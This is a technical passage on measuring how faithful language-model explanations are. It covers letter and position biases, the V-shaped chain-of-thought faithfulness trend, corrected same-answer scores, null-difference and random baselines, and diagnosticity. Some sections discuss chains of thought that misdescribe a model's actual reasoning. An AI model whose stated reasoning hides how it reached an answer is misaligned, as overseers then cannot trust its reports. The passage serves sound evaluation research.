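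The table shows the results of all seven checks on four invented models, using four-option questions whose correct answers are spread evenly across the options. The constant model always gives "A" a probability of 0.98. The compressed model gives "A" a probability between 0.95 and 0.98. The competent model gives the correct option 0.997 and the others 0.001 each. The guesser gives every option 0.25 and picks one at random.

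| Check | Constant | Compressed | Competent | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 100% | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Entropy across questions | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Range of the probability of "A" | 0 | 0.03 | 0.996 | 0 |
| Range of the log-odds of "A" | 0 | 0.95 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Within 0.5% of either end | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Answer changes after random deletion | 0% | 0% | Depends on the words | 75% |
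| Same letter after shuffling | 100% | 100% | 25% | 25% |

Unlike shuffling or entropy, the probabilities can distinguish the competent model from the guesser, because the guesser's answers vary while its probabilities stay the same.

When answer options are shuffled, a model's answers can change for reasons other than the options' positions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that small models switched between right and wrong on 25 to 30 per cent of items from an American law school admission test, against 0.5 to 6.2 per cent for the strongest models. About as many of the small models' answers became right as became wrong, which the paper attributes to randomness. This balance is weak evidence of randomness, because a model that always picks "A" would also produce it. With five options and evenly spread correct answers, that model would switch on 16 per cent of items in each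 direction. The paper's counts of the letters chosen, which did not differ significantly from an even spread, are better evidence against a position bias.

A model may favour either a letter or a place in the list. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) describes moving the correct answer through all four positions and finding that some models avoided D. Because D was always last, the test could not show whether those models avoided the letter or the position. Relabelling the options while keeping their order would distinguish the two. *SCOPE* (2025) instead estimates the preference from prompts with no meaningful content, so the result does not depend on a particular set of questions.

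By late 2026, the strongest models still had a small position bias in English. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D, and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. A model that always answers "A" would have a gap of 100 points. The gap for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model tested, was 56.9 points when the prompt included five worked examples and 15.3 with none. For GPT-5.2, it ranged from 2.2 to 8.1 points across four prompting methods. Models that reason at length before answering showed almost no position bias.

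The bias was often larger in languages other than English. With a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic. The step-by-step prompt also cut Qwen3-1.7B's gap in English from 15.3 points to 5.1, so a letter bias may affect only one side of a test that compares answers given with and without written reasoning. An evaluator should therefore run the check in the language and with the prompt that the faithfulness test will use.

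### The V-shaped trend in chain-of-thought faithfulness

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether this reasoning affects the answer by cutting chains short or inserting mistakes. For a 175-billion-parameter model, the chain changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems.

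To compare models of different sizes, they used a measure that needs less computation: the share of questions that get the same answer with and without a chain of thought. If the answer is the same, they argued, the model may have settled on it before writing the reasoning, so there is no strong reason to think the reasoning is faithful, though they acknowledged that it still could be. They justified the measure by noting that it ranked the eight tasks in nearly the same order as the fuller tests. Those tests had used only the 175-billion-parameter model, so the agreement is little evidence that the measure works for small models.

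Across models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, the same-answer rate on most tasks was high for small models, lower for mid-sized ones, and high again for the largest. The 13-billion-parameter model had the lowest rate on six of the eight tasks and therefore seemed the most faithful. Lanham and colleagues suspected that the smaller models were not capable enough to use a chain of thought. They concluded that models seemed to produce faithful reasoning on a given task only if they were capable enough but not too capable.

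*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the comparison on the same eight benchmarks with three open model families, because Anthropic had not released the original models. On ARC-Easy, the smallest Pythia DPO model, with 70 million parameters, gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought 100 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was 22.8 per cent, slightly below chance. Llama 2 70B gave the same answer 91.9 per cent of the time and was about 92 per cent accurate. Both models look highly unfaithful by the same-answer measure.

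On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the correct answer in the original data was always "A". Without a chain of thought, Pythia DPO 70M scored 100 per cent because it always chose "A", while Llama 2 70B scored 42 per cent. After the researchers shuffled the options, Pythia DPO 70M scored 26 per cent and Llama 2 70B scored 46 per cent. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model almost never chose "A", so shuffling raised its score from 0.8 to 24.4 per cent.

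Shuffling the dataset corrected the accuracy figures but did not change the faithfulness measure. Pythia DPO 70M still gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought on 99.2 per cent of the shuffled TruthfulQA questions, because each question's options were in the same order in both conditions.

### Why the corrected score follows accuracy

Bentham and colleagues corrected for letter habits by dividing the same-answer rate by the rate at which a model keeps the same letter after shuffling:

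corrected score = S / N

S is the share of questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought. N is the share on which it picks the same letter before and after the answer options are shuffled, with no chain of thought either time. A higher corrected score still means less faithful explanations.

The correction flattened most of the V for the Pythia models, whose high same-answer rates at small sizes came largely from a habit of repeating the same letter. It also strengthened the linear relationship between the score and accuracy, raising R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line based on the other accounts for, from 0.025 to 0.74. The original score was also related to accuracy, but the relationship was V-shaped, so a straight line fit it poorly. The same-answer rate was high both for weak models that repeated a letter and for strong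 models that repeated the correct answer.

To see where the link comes from, suppose there are four options and a random shuffle is equally likely to put the correct one at any letter. A constant model has S = 1 and N = 1. A random guesser repeats its answer by chance a quarter of the time, so S and N are both 1/4. An always-correct model has S = 1, but the correct option keeps its letter only a quarter of the time, so N = 1/4.

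| Model | Accuracy | S | N | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "A" | 25% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always guesses | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Always correct | 100% | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Knows half, otherwise "A" | 62.5% | 1 | 0.625 | 1.6 |
| Knows half, otherwise guesses | 62.5% | 0.625 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

A model that always answers a share k of the questions correctly, with or without a chain of thought, and picks at random on the rest has an accuracy of k + (1 − k)/4. S equals this accuracy, because the model repeats all of its correct answers on the first group and a quarter of its random picks. N is 1/4, so the corrected score is exactly four times the accuracy, whatever the chains of thought contain. With five options, as in the algebra benchmark, it would be five times the accuracy.

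The last two rows of the table show another problem. Both models have learned half the answers. On the other questions, one always answers "A" and the other guesses. The first never changes its answer after a chain, while the second changes 37.5 per cent of its answers. The first therefore scores as less faithful on the original measure but more faithful on the corrected one. Two models that have learned the same answers can thus get different corrected scores because of how they respond to the remaining questions.

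Bentham and colleagues ran another experiment that allows a numerical check. They gave the options in one order without a chain and in a different order with one, then counted how often the model chose the same option by content. This rate should be 1/4 for both a constant model and a guesser, and 1 for an always-correct model. Multiplying it by four gives the same 1, 1 and 4 as the correction. These are the ARC-Easy results:

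| Model | Accuracy without a chain, original order | Same answer, original order | Same option, different orders | Last column × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia DPO 70M | 22.8% | 100.0% | 25.0% | 1.00 |
| Pythia DPO 410M | 25.1% | 90.9% | 26.5% | 1.06 |
| Pythia DPO 1B | 23.2% | 39.6% | 23.0% | 0.92 |
| Pythia DPO 2.8B | 24.4% | 34.2% | 24.2% | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.4% | 75.9% | 67.3% | 2.69 |
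| Llama 2 13B | 83.5% | 82.9% | 75.4% | 3.02 |
| Llama 2 70B | 92.4% | 91.9% | 89.2% | 3.57 |

The Pythia models are all near 1, and the Llama models rise towards 4 as their accuracy increases. The Llama figures are slightly below four times accuracy, as expected if the chain sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. Across all the tasks in this experiment, R² with accuracy was even higher, at 0.862. The Pythia and Llama results are safer to rely on than those for the third family, FLAN-T5, because the paper gives identical ARC-Easy figures for three FLAN-T5 models of very different sizes, which looks like an error.

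High accuracy also limits how low the original measure can go. On ARC-Easy, Llama 2 70B answered 92.35 per cent of questions correctly without a chain of thought and 91.80 per cent with one. It must have been right both times on at least 92.35 + 91.80 − 100 = 84.15 per cent of questions, so its same-answer rate had to be at least that high, whether or not it used the chain of thought.

Bentham and colleagues advised against using the rate of changed answers to measure faithfulness. Their correction stops models that always give the same answer from being wrongly scored as unfaithful, but the corrected score mostly measures accuracy. They couldn't tell whether Anthropic's small models tended to pick a particular letter, so the left side of the original V may have another cause. A preference for certain letters cannot explain the right side, because the same-answer rate also rose with model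 size on Lanham and colleagues' addition problems, which had no answer options.

### Where the test stands

Researchers still use Lanham and colleagues' interventions. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested each model on 50 questions per dataset that the model had answered correctly, replacing its chain of thought with an ellipsis or with reasoning that implied the opposite answer. The most-common-answer check would still be needed, because a model that always outputs "A" would be correct on every question whose answer is "A" and so would not be screened out by selecting correct answers.

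*Reasoning Theater* (2026) supports the idea that large models often settle on an answer early. It reports that, on MMLU questions, researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal activity at the start of its reasoning, and more accurately in larger models. A high same-answer rate in a large model may therefore reflect early decisions as well as accuracy, since a model that answers a question correctly twice gives the same answer both times.

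An unchanged answer is still a poor test of whether the reasoning is honest. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) describes chains of thought that influenced the answer but misdescribed the model's reasoning, and others that correctly acknowledged a cue without changing the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) classes the tests in Lanham's and Bentham's papers as ones that intervene on the chain of thought. It also reports that training a model to do better on one such test did not consistently improve its results on others.

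A model's faithfulness score does not necessarily rise with its accuracy. *RFEval* (2026) measures whether a model's answer follows from reasoning that argues for a wrong conclusion, so a model can be faithful and wrong. After adjustment for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between this score and accuracy was only 0.09 (confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31).

### Justifying a cut-off

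No single threshold for entropy or for the share of the most common answer separates usable models from unusable ones. Malik and colleagues instead required a model's accuracy to exceed both chance and the accuracy of always giving the most common label by two standard errors. They also required balanced accuracy, which is calculated separately for each correct label and then averaged, to exceed chance by the same margin.

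The margin needed above chance depends on the number of questions. When chance is 25 per cent and the labels are evenly spread, a model needs about 25.7 per cent accuracy to pass on 14,042 questions and 28.9 per cent on 500, so a model with 27 per cent would pass only the larger test. If a model passes either test, its answers carry some information about the task, but its probabilities may still vary too little to separate good explanations from bad ones. A classifier can be highly accurate with outputs that only range from 0.49 to 0.51.

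For deletion scores, the evaluator can base the cut-off on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose that difference is 0.05 in comprehensiveness. If a model's output stays between 0.95 and 0.98 whatever is deleted, the scores of two explanations of the same prediction can differ by at most 0.03, so the model fails the check for this comparison.

The evaluator should set the threshold before seeing the faithfulness results. In a later study of model size, *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) counted a model as capable if it got the steps right in at least half of its runs. Xin fixed this threshold before inspecting the large models' results. This prevents a researcher from choosing the threshold that gives the most attractive trend, but the choice of 0.5 still needs its own justification.

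Models that fail the check should stay in the published table, with their check results beside their scores. Dropping every near-constant model from the Pythia comparison would have removed most of the left side of the V, and readers would not have known it existed.

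## Setting a baseline with empty inputs and random explanations

Models that pass these checks can still differ widely in how far their outputs move, so their scores need a common scale. A comprehensiveness of 0.0225 is good if the model's output can fall by only 0.03, but poor if it can fall by 0.9. Evaluators tell these cases apart with two baselines, the model's output on an empty input and the score of an explanation that ranks the words at random.

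### The null difference

Carton and colleagues measure how much a whole text matters to a prediction by removing all of it. If m(x) is again the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full input, then:

null difference = m(x) − m(empty input)

They reason that deleting a rationale should not lower the probability much more than deleting everything does, and that a rationale on its own should not do much worse than no text at all. They therefore divide both scores by the null difference:

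normalized comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

normalized sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / null difference

Sufficiency is still the fall in probability, but its ratio is subtracted from 1, so higher is better for both normalized scores. A rationale that contains the whole input gets 1 on both, and an empty rationale gets 0. In the film-review example, comprehensiveness was 0.55 and sufficiency was 0.05. If the model gives the full review a probability of 0.90 and an empty one 0.25, the null difference is 0.65. Normalized comprehensiveness is then 0.55 / 0.65 = 0.85, and normalized sufficiency is 1 − 0.05 / 0.65 = 0.92.

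Carton and colleagues applied these formulas to human rationales from six datasets. One contains Wikipedia comments, some of them personal attacks, two contain film reviews, and three pair a text with a question or claim. They trained four kinds of model on each dataset: logistic regression, random forests (which combine many decision trees), LSTMs (an older type of neural network that reads a text in order) and RoBERTa. Before normalization, the rationales looked less sufficient for RoBERTa than for weaker models, and normalization corrected this. But it also gave logistic regression very high scores for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness on the shorter film reviews. The model's probabilities often lay between 0.5 and 0.7, so its null differences were small, and dividing by them inflated the scores.

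The correction was largest for comments that the attack detector judged harmless. Annotators were highlighting attacks, so on average they highlighted less than 5 per cent of the words in these comments, and they highlighted nothing in the comment ending "have a good one". That comment's reversed sufficiency of 0.971 reflects a fall of 0.029. Because an empty rationale is the same as an empty input, this fall equals the null difference. Normalized sufficiency is therefore 1 − 0.029 / 0.029 = 0, which means the rationale added nothing to the detector's default output.

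Normalization can also show when a default is not the cause of a difference in scores between classes. On the longer film reviews and a reading-comprehension dataset, normalized comprehensiveness was still higher for negative or "false" predictions than for positive or "true" ones. Models can learn defaults from balanced data too. RoBERTa learned a strong bias towards "neutral" on a dataset with three equally common classes.

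Some differences between models remain after normalization. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after its first pass through the training data, but its normalized scores kept changing over the next few passes, and the version with the best comprehensiveness was not always the most accurate. Most of the changes were modest, but Carton and colleagues warn that they could still affect the result of a close comparison. An evaluator should therefore score several saved versions of each model and distrust any gap between models that is smaller than the spread among those versions' scores.

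Weaker regularization, which lets the weights of a logistic regression grow, also raised the model's normalized scores. Normalization divides out any change that only stretches the outputs, so the model must also have changed how it used the words. On the reading-comprehension data, the scores rose even though the model never learned the task.

### Errors grow when the null difference is small

The compressed four-feature model outputs 0.98 on the full input and 0.95 on an empty one, so its null difference is 0.03. Dividing its AOPC comprehensiveness by the null difference gives 0.0225 / 0.03 = 0.75 for the correct explanation and 0.01575 / 0.03 = 0.525 for the swapped one. These match the responsive model's scores because the scale factor e multiplies both the comprehensiveness and the null difference, so it cancels.

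Dividing by the null difference also magnifies errors. If random variation in the outputs raises the measured comprehensiveness by 0.01, the compressed model's normalized score rises by 0.01 / 0.03 = 0.33, from 0.75 to 1.08. The responsive model's score rises by only 0.01, because its null difference is 1. The compressed model's error of 0.33 is larger than the gap of 0.225 between its scores for the correct and swapped explanations. The error was larger than the gap by the same proportion before the division (0.01 compared with 0.00675), so normalization makes scores comparable across models but no more precise.

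Averaging over many inputs reduces independent errors. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the gap between the compressed model's two explanations reaches twice its standard error after about 18 inputs, while one input is enough for the responsive model. Averaging does not reduce errors that always go in the same direction, such as the effect of feeding a model strangely shortened text.

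The output on the empty input can be wrong as well. If it is 0.96 instead of 0.95, the compressed model's normalized score for the correct explanation becomes 1.00, and if it is 0.94, the score becomes 0.625. Errors of the same size leave the responsive model's score between 0.745 and 0.755. Researchers also define the empty input differently. Carton and colleagues delete every word but keep the special markers that show where a text begins and ends, while others replace the whole sequence with zeros. The same model may respond differently to the two.

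### Clipping, zeros and averages

For a constant model, the null difference is 0 and both normalized scores are 0/0. Programmers often avoid this by adding a tiny number to the denominator. Comprehensiveness then becomes 0, as if the explanation had failed, and sufficiency becomes 1 if the program uses the formula above. Carton and colleagues write sufficiency as the rationale's reversed sufficiency minus that of an empty rationale, all divided by the null difference, which becomes 0 when the tiny number is added. The two formulas agree for every other model, but one gives a constant model the best possible score and the other gives it the worst. It is safer to record the score as undefined and report how many inputs this affected.

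The null difference can also be negative. Suppose an attack detector gives "no attack" a probability of 0.97 for an empty input and 0.80 for a mildly rude comment. The null difference is −0.17, which Carton and colleagues replace with 0. With two classes, the null difference can be negative only when the model predicts its default class, so dropping these inputs reduces that class's share of the predictions being averaged.

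Clipping negative falls in probability to 0 had little effect on Carton and colleagues' unnormalized results, but it matters more for a near-constant model. If deleting a useless rationale changes the compressed model's output only through noise, by +0.01 or −0.01 equally often, the average fall is 0. Clipping raises that average to 0.005, and dividing by 0.03 gives the rationale a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.17. Carton and colleagues found low but positive scores for their RoBERTa models before any training. They attributed these scores to random noise, and clipping would turn such noise into a positive average.

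They also cap normalized scores at 1. If the film-review model had given an empty review 0.50, normalized comprehensiveness would be 0.55 / 0.40 = 1.375, and the cap would reduce it to 1. The score can exceed 1 because the review without "superb" still contains "drags", which lowers the probability of "positive" below the 0.50 for an empty review. The null difference is therefore not an upper limit, and some researchers search for the best and worst attainable scores instead. An evaluator who keeps the null difference should publish the share of scores that hit the cap, because the cap gives explanations of different quality the same score.

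To summarize results across inputs, an evaluator can average the ratios that the formulas above give for each input, or average comprehensiveness and the null difference separately and divide the first average by the second. Suppose one review has a comprehensiveness of 0.45 and a null difference of 0.90, and another has 0.01 for both. Their ratios are 0.5 and 1, which average 0.75, while the ratio of the averages is 0.51. If an error of 0.01 reduces the second review's comprehensiveness to 0, the average ratio drops to 0.25, but the ratio of the averages only drops to 0.49.

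The ratio of averages is steadier because inputs with a small null difference carry little weight, but these inputs can make up most of a dataset. If a detector's null difference is 0.92 for attacks and 0.01 for harmless comments, and a tenth of the comments are attacks, those attacks carry 91 per cent of the weight. Reporting each predicted class separately makes this imbalance visible.

### Random explanations

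Dividing by the null difference does not help when a model falls back on a default answer whenever words are missing. The detector described earlier gave "attack" 0.95 for a complete abusive comment and 0.03 once any words were removed. If it also gives an empty comment 0.03, the null difference is 0.92, and every rationale gets a normalized comprehensiveness of 1 and a normalized sufficiency of 0. A random ranking of the words gets the same two scores, so comparing rationales with random rankings reveals the problem.

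Random rankings proved useful when Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) studied explanations of models on unfamiliar kinds of text in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*. They trained the language model BERT on one set of reviews at a time and tested it on other reviews from the same source and from two different sources. They scored five attribution methods and a random ranking, averaging the normalized scores over rationales of 2, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the text. They expected explanations to become less faithful on unfamiliar text, just as predictions become less accurate.

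In many cases the scores rose instead. The table gives the normalized comprehensiveness of DeepLift for a model trained on Yelp reviews. DeepLift is an attribution method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input.

| Test reviews | Model's F1 | Random | DeepLift | DeepLift − random | DeepLift / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 96.9 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1.33 |
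| Film reviews, single sentences | 86.8 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 1.24 |
| Film reviews, full length | 88.6 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 1.21 |

Deleting words had more effect on the unfamiliar reviews, whichever words were deleted. DeepLift's scores rose by 0.05 and 0.07, but the random scores rose by the same amounts, so DeepLift's margin was 0.04 each time. Its higher scores therefore don't show that its explanations became more faithful.

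An explanation method's score can rise while its advantage over random explanations shrinks. With the same Yelp model, the normalized sufficiency of scaled attention (attention weights multiplied by their gradients) rose from 0.32 on Yelp to 0.45 on single-sentence film reviews. The score for random explanations rose from 0.23 to 0.41, so the margin fell from 0.09 to 0.04.

Some attribution methods did no better than chance. For a model trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of groceries, random rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, against 0.25 for DeepLift and 0.22 for plain attention. DeepLift also scored lower than random rankings, 0.15 against 0.20, when the model was both trained and tested on grocery reviews. Scaled attention did better than random rankings in every test.

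Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using an attribution method on unfamiliar text only if it beats a random ranking, and they suggest that a larger margin means a more faithful explanation. The recommendation holds for any model whose scores the evaluator can measure precisely enough. The size of the margin needs more careful interpretation, because compression in the model's outputs also shrinks the margin.

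### Subtracting the random score or dividing by it

In the four-feature model, removing i features at random lowers the output by i/4 on average, so the average AOPC comprehensiveness of random rankings is (0.25 + 0.50 + 0.75 + 1.00) / 4 = 0.625. For the compressed version, the average is 0.03 × 0.625 = 0.01875.

| Comprehensiveness | Responsive, correct | Responsive, swapped | Compressed, correct | Compressed, swapped |
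|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.0225 | 0.01575 |
| Minus random | 0.125 | −0.10 | 0.00375 | −0.003 |
| Minus random, then divided by the null difference | 0.125 | −0.10 | 0.125 | −0.10 |
| Divided by random | 1.20 | 0.84 | 1.20 | 0.84 |

Both methods show that the swapped explanation is worse than random, which is hard to see from a raw score of 0.525. Subtraction alone does not remove the scale factor, so the compressed model's correct explanation looks barely better than chance until the evaluator also divides by the null difference. Dividing by the random score cancels the scale factor in one step.

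When sufficiency is scored as 1 minus the fall in probability, dividing the correct explanation's score by the random score does not fully cancel the difference in scale between the models. The ratio is (1 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.625) = 1.33 for the responsive model but (1 − 0.015) / (1 − 0.01875) = 1.004 for the compressed one. Normalizing by the null difference first gives 1.33 for both.

Dividing an explanation's score by the random score gives misleading results when the random score is near zero. On DeYoung and colleagues' trial reports, the ratio for attention's comprehensiveness is −0.002 / −0.001 = 2, which suggests that attention was twice as good as random when it was slightly worse. The ratio on their film reviews is similar, at 0.129 / 0.058 = 2.2. Subtracting the random score instead clearly separates the two datasets, giving −0.001 for the trial reports and 0.071 for the film reviews.

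A ratio to the random score can be hard to interpret even when the random score isn't too small. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* divides each normalized score by the random score to compare models trained on about 100 languages with models trained on one. On French tasks, the average ratio for comprehensiveness was 1.51 for a French RoBERTa and 1.055 for XLM-R, its multilingual counterpart, although XLM-R was more accurate (0.851 against 0.822). The paper concludes that the larger a multilingual model is, the less faithful its explanations are compared with those of single-language models.

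A low ratio may mean that the explanations were poor, or that deleting random words changed the model's output a lot. Normalized comprehensiveness is capped at 1, so a model with a random score of 0.8 cannot have a ratio above 1.25, even with perfect explanations. The paper links a larger gap to splitting words into more pieces. If losing one piece can spoil a whole word, more splitting might also raise the random score. Publishing the random scores beside the ratios would help readers tell the two causes apart.

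The gap also depended on how the evaluators removed words. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) proposed "soft" scores, which are computed by blanking out part of each word's numerical representation in proportion to its attribution, instead of deleting whole words. With soft comprehensiveness, the French ratios were 1.095 and 1.099.

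One random ranking per input is a poor baseline, whichever operation the evaluator chooses. On the responsive model, a single random ranking can score from 0.50 to 0.75. The standard deviation is 0.07, more than half the correct explanation's advantage over the random average. Averaging the scores of 20 random rankings cuts the standard deviation to 0.016.

### Diagnosticity

Random explanations can also test whether a faithfulness score works. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) define a score's diagnosticity as the probability that the more faithful of two explanations gets the better score. To estimate it, they needed pairs in which the more faithful explanation was known, so they paired attributions from established methods such as LIME with random ones and assumed that the established method was almost always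 more faithful. They prove that if this assumption fails in a small share of pairs, the estimate is off by at most that share.

The test used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers. For BERT, comprehensiveness gave the real attribution a better score than the random one in 76.7 per cent of pairs on average, and sufficiency did so in 73.6 per cent. A cruder metric, which records whether deleting the most important word changes the model's answer, did so in only 8.1 per cent.

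The 8.1 per cent figure is far below the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin, mostly because of ties. Deleting one word rarely changes an answer, so both explanations in a pair usually get 0, and Chan and colleagues count a tie as a failure. If a tie counted as half a success, the figure could be as high as 8.1 + 91.9 / 2 = 54 per cent. The crude score carries little information, but it does not systematically favour random explanations.

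On a constant model, every pair of explanations ties on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The diagnosticity of both metrics is therefore 0 per cent if the evaluator counts ties as failures, and 50 per cent if the evaluator counts each tie as half a success. The second figure is more sensible, because a metric that assigned random scores would also get 50 per cent.

Ties may also explain some puzzling results from Zhao and Aletras, who used the stricter rule. Averaged over five attribution methods and four datasets, the diagnosticity of normalized comprehensiveness was 39.4 per cent and that of normalized sufficiency 34.9 per cent, far below what Chan and colleagues reported for the raw scores. Clipping creates ties by turning many different results into exactly 0 or exactly 1. Real attributions that lost to random ones would also lower the figures, and only a count of the ties could show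 which happened. The soft scores did better, at 52.9 and 46.2 per cent, but part of that gain could come from the counting rule, because removing a little of every word may produce fewer ties.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) splits ties and extends the test to explanations in ordinary sentences. Random text could not serve as the unfaithful explanation because it would not be a meaningful explanation, so Zaman and Srivastava changed what a language model treats as fact, mostly by adding statements to its prompt. In one version of the model Rihanna is a researcher, and in another she is a lawyer. Both versions answer "No" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second, so a good metric should score it above the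 lawyer explanation for the first version.

Zaman and Srivastava ran this test on fact-checking, analogies, counting objects and reasoning in several steps. The best score varied with the task and the model. The most reliable score overall came from one of Lanham and colleagues' interventions, which replaces the chain of thought with an ellipsis. Scores that measure changes in probability were generally better at telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones than scores that only record whether the answer changed, but they could be too sensitive to noise and to the choice of model. To be sure which explanations were faithful, Zaman and Srivastava wrote most of them from templates or with another model's help, which they acknowledge makes the explanations less realistic.

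An earlier version of the paper shows how much the treatment of ties can matter. In that version, Zaman and Srivastava counted ties as failures. One test inserts words into the input and checks whether the explanation mentions them, and it had a diagnosticity of 0.000 on all four tasks with both models. This means the faithful explanation never got the better score. But if inserting a word seldom changes the answer, both explanations pass the test and tie, and a diagnosticity of 0.5 would describe that better.

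The published version also uses the signed change in probability after the reasoning is corrupted, rather than the absolute change, because a rise in the model's confidence doesn't show that it relied on the reasoning. Absolute values would also give a near-constant model a positive faithfulness score from noise alone, much as clipping does.

An evaluator can measure diagnosticity separately for each model in a comparison. If every comprehensiveness score of the four-feature models had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the correct explanation would score higher than a random ranking about 97 per cent of the time on the responsive model. On the compressed model, it would do so about 60 per cent of the time. Normalizing by the null difference does not change these percentages if both explanations of an input have the same null difference and no scores are clipped.

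A low score could be due to a flawed metric or a poor attribution method. When DeepLift scored worse than random rankings on grocery reviews, either comprehensiveness misjudged it or its rankings were poor. Editing the model's facts helps to distinguish these cases because it provides an explanation known to be correct, which can be scored as well. If the model's output is constant, the two cases can't be distinguished, because an attribution method's ranking of the words is no more or less faithful than a random one.

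### Choosing a baseline

The evaluator should measure diagnosticity first, because if it is near 50 per cent for one of the models, neither baseline will make that model's scores informative. The evaluator should also split ties evenly, report how many there were, and use enough pairs to distinguish 50 per cent from, say, 55.

The null difference is useful for comparing two models on the same data when one has compressed outputs or a default class. It requires only one extra run of the model per input. The evaluator should set a minimum null difference in advance. If noise changes outputs by about 0.01, a minimum of 0.1 keeps that noise from changing a normalized score by more than about 0.1. The compressed model's null difference of 0.03 is below that minimum, so its scores would be usable only as averages over many inputs, not individually.

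Random rankings are necessary when deleting words may itself change the output. This can happen with unfamiliar text, across different datasets, or when the model gives a default answer for masked inputs. Random rankings also take more compute, because each one has to be scored separately. Chan and colleagues count five model runs for each comprehensiveness score, one per rationale length, so 20 random rankings add 100 runs per input.

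The best way to compare models is to use both baselines, by normalizing the scores and then subtracting the normalized random score. Dividing by the random score instead works only when that score is clearly above zero. Neither baseline corrects saturation. In Delaunay's example of two redundant cues, if the model outputs 0.5 for an empty input, deleting one cue gives a normalized comprehensiveness of (0.989 − 0.943) / (0.989 − 0.5) = 0.09, even though this removes half of the evidence.

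## Rescaling by the best and worst attainable scores

Dividing by the null difference sometimes gives scores above 1, because deleting part of an input can lower the output further than deleting all of it. Edin and colleagues instead find the lowest and highest AOPC that any ordering of the features produces for each model and input. They then report where an explanation's score lies between these limits, which they call Normalized AOPC.

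### Calculating the rescaled score

The highest AOPC over all orderings is the best possible comprehensiveness for that model and input. The lowest is the worst possible comprehensiveness and also the best possible sufficiency, because sufficiency removes the same features in reverse order. The rescaled score is:

Normalized AOPC = (score − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

This is the form in the paper's algorithm. The paper's displayed equation subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would give scores between −1 and 0. With the algorithm's form, the best comprehensiveness is 1 and the best sufficiency is 0.

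Edin and colleagues illustrate the problem with two linear models: the four-feature model with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another with weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both output 1.0 when every feature is present and 0 when none is, so dividing by the null difference changes nothing. The weights are a perfectly faithful attribution for both models, but their comprehensiveness is 0.75 on the first and (0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.90 on the second.

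The second model scores higher only because it relies mostly on one feature. Its lower limit is (0 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.35, and the first model's is 0.50. Rescaling gives both attributions full marks:

(0.75 − 0.50) / (0.75 − 0.50) = 1

(0.90 − 0.35) / (0.90 − 0.35) = 1

On the first model, the explanation that swaps the strongest and weakest features had a comprehensiveness of 0.525. Rescaling changes this to 0.025 / 0.25 = 0.10, which is easier to recognise as a bad score.

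### Compression cancels out, but saturation does not

Take any model f and compress it to h(x) = c + e·f(x), with e above 0. The rescaled score stays the same, for three reasons:

1. Compression multiplies the AOPC of every ordering by e, because c cancels.
2. Multiplying every AOPC by the same positive number does not change which ordering has the highest or lowest. If f has limits L and U, h has limits eL and eU.
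3. If an explanation has an AOPC of A on f, its rescaled score on h is (eA − eL) / (eU − eL) = (A − L) / (U − L), which is its rescaled score on f.

For the compressed four-feature model with e = 0.03, the worst and best attainable scores are 0.015 and 0.0225. Rescaling changes the correct explanation's score from 0.0225 to 1 and the swapped explanation's score from 0.01575 to 0.10, the same values as on the responsive model.

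If e is 0, the model is constant, so both limits are 0 and the rescaled score is 0/0, which is undefined. The score is also undefined for a model that drops to the same default output whenever any word is missing, because every ordering then has the same AOPC. This is better than dividing by the null difference, which gave every explanation of such a model a perfect comprehensiveness of 1.

The proof does not cover saturation, because converting log-odds to probabilities is nonlinear. Suppose a model's log-odds are eight times the four-feature sum, so its probability runs from 0.5 to 0.9997. The correct explanation still scores 1, since removing the strongest features first still causes the largest falls. But the swapped explanation now scores 0.013 instead of 0.10. Computing AOPC from the log-odds brings its score back to 0.10.

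### Searching for the limits

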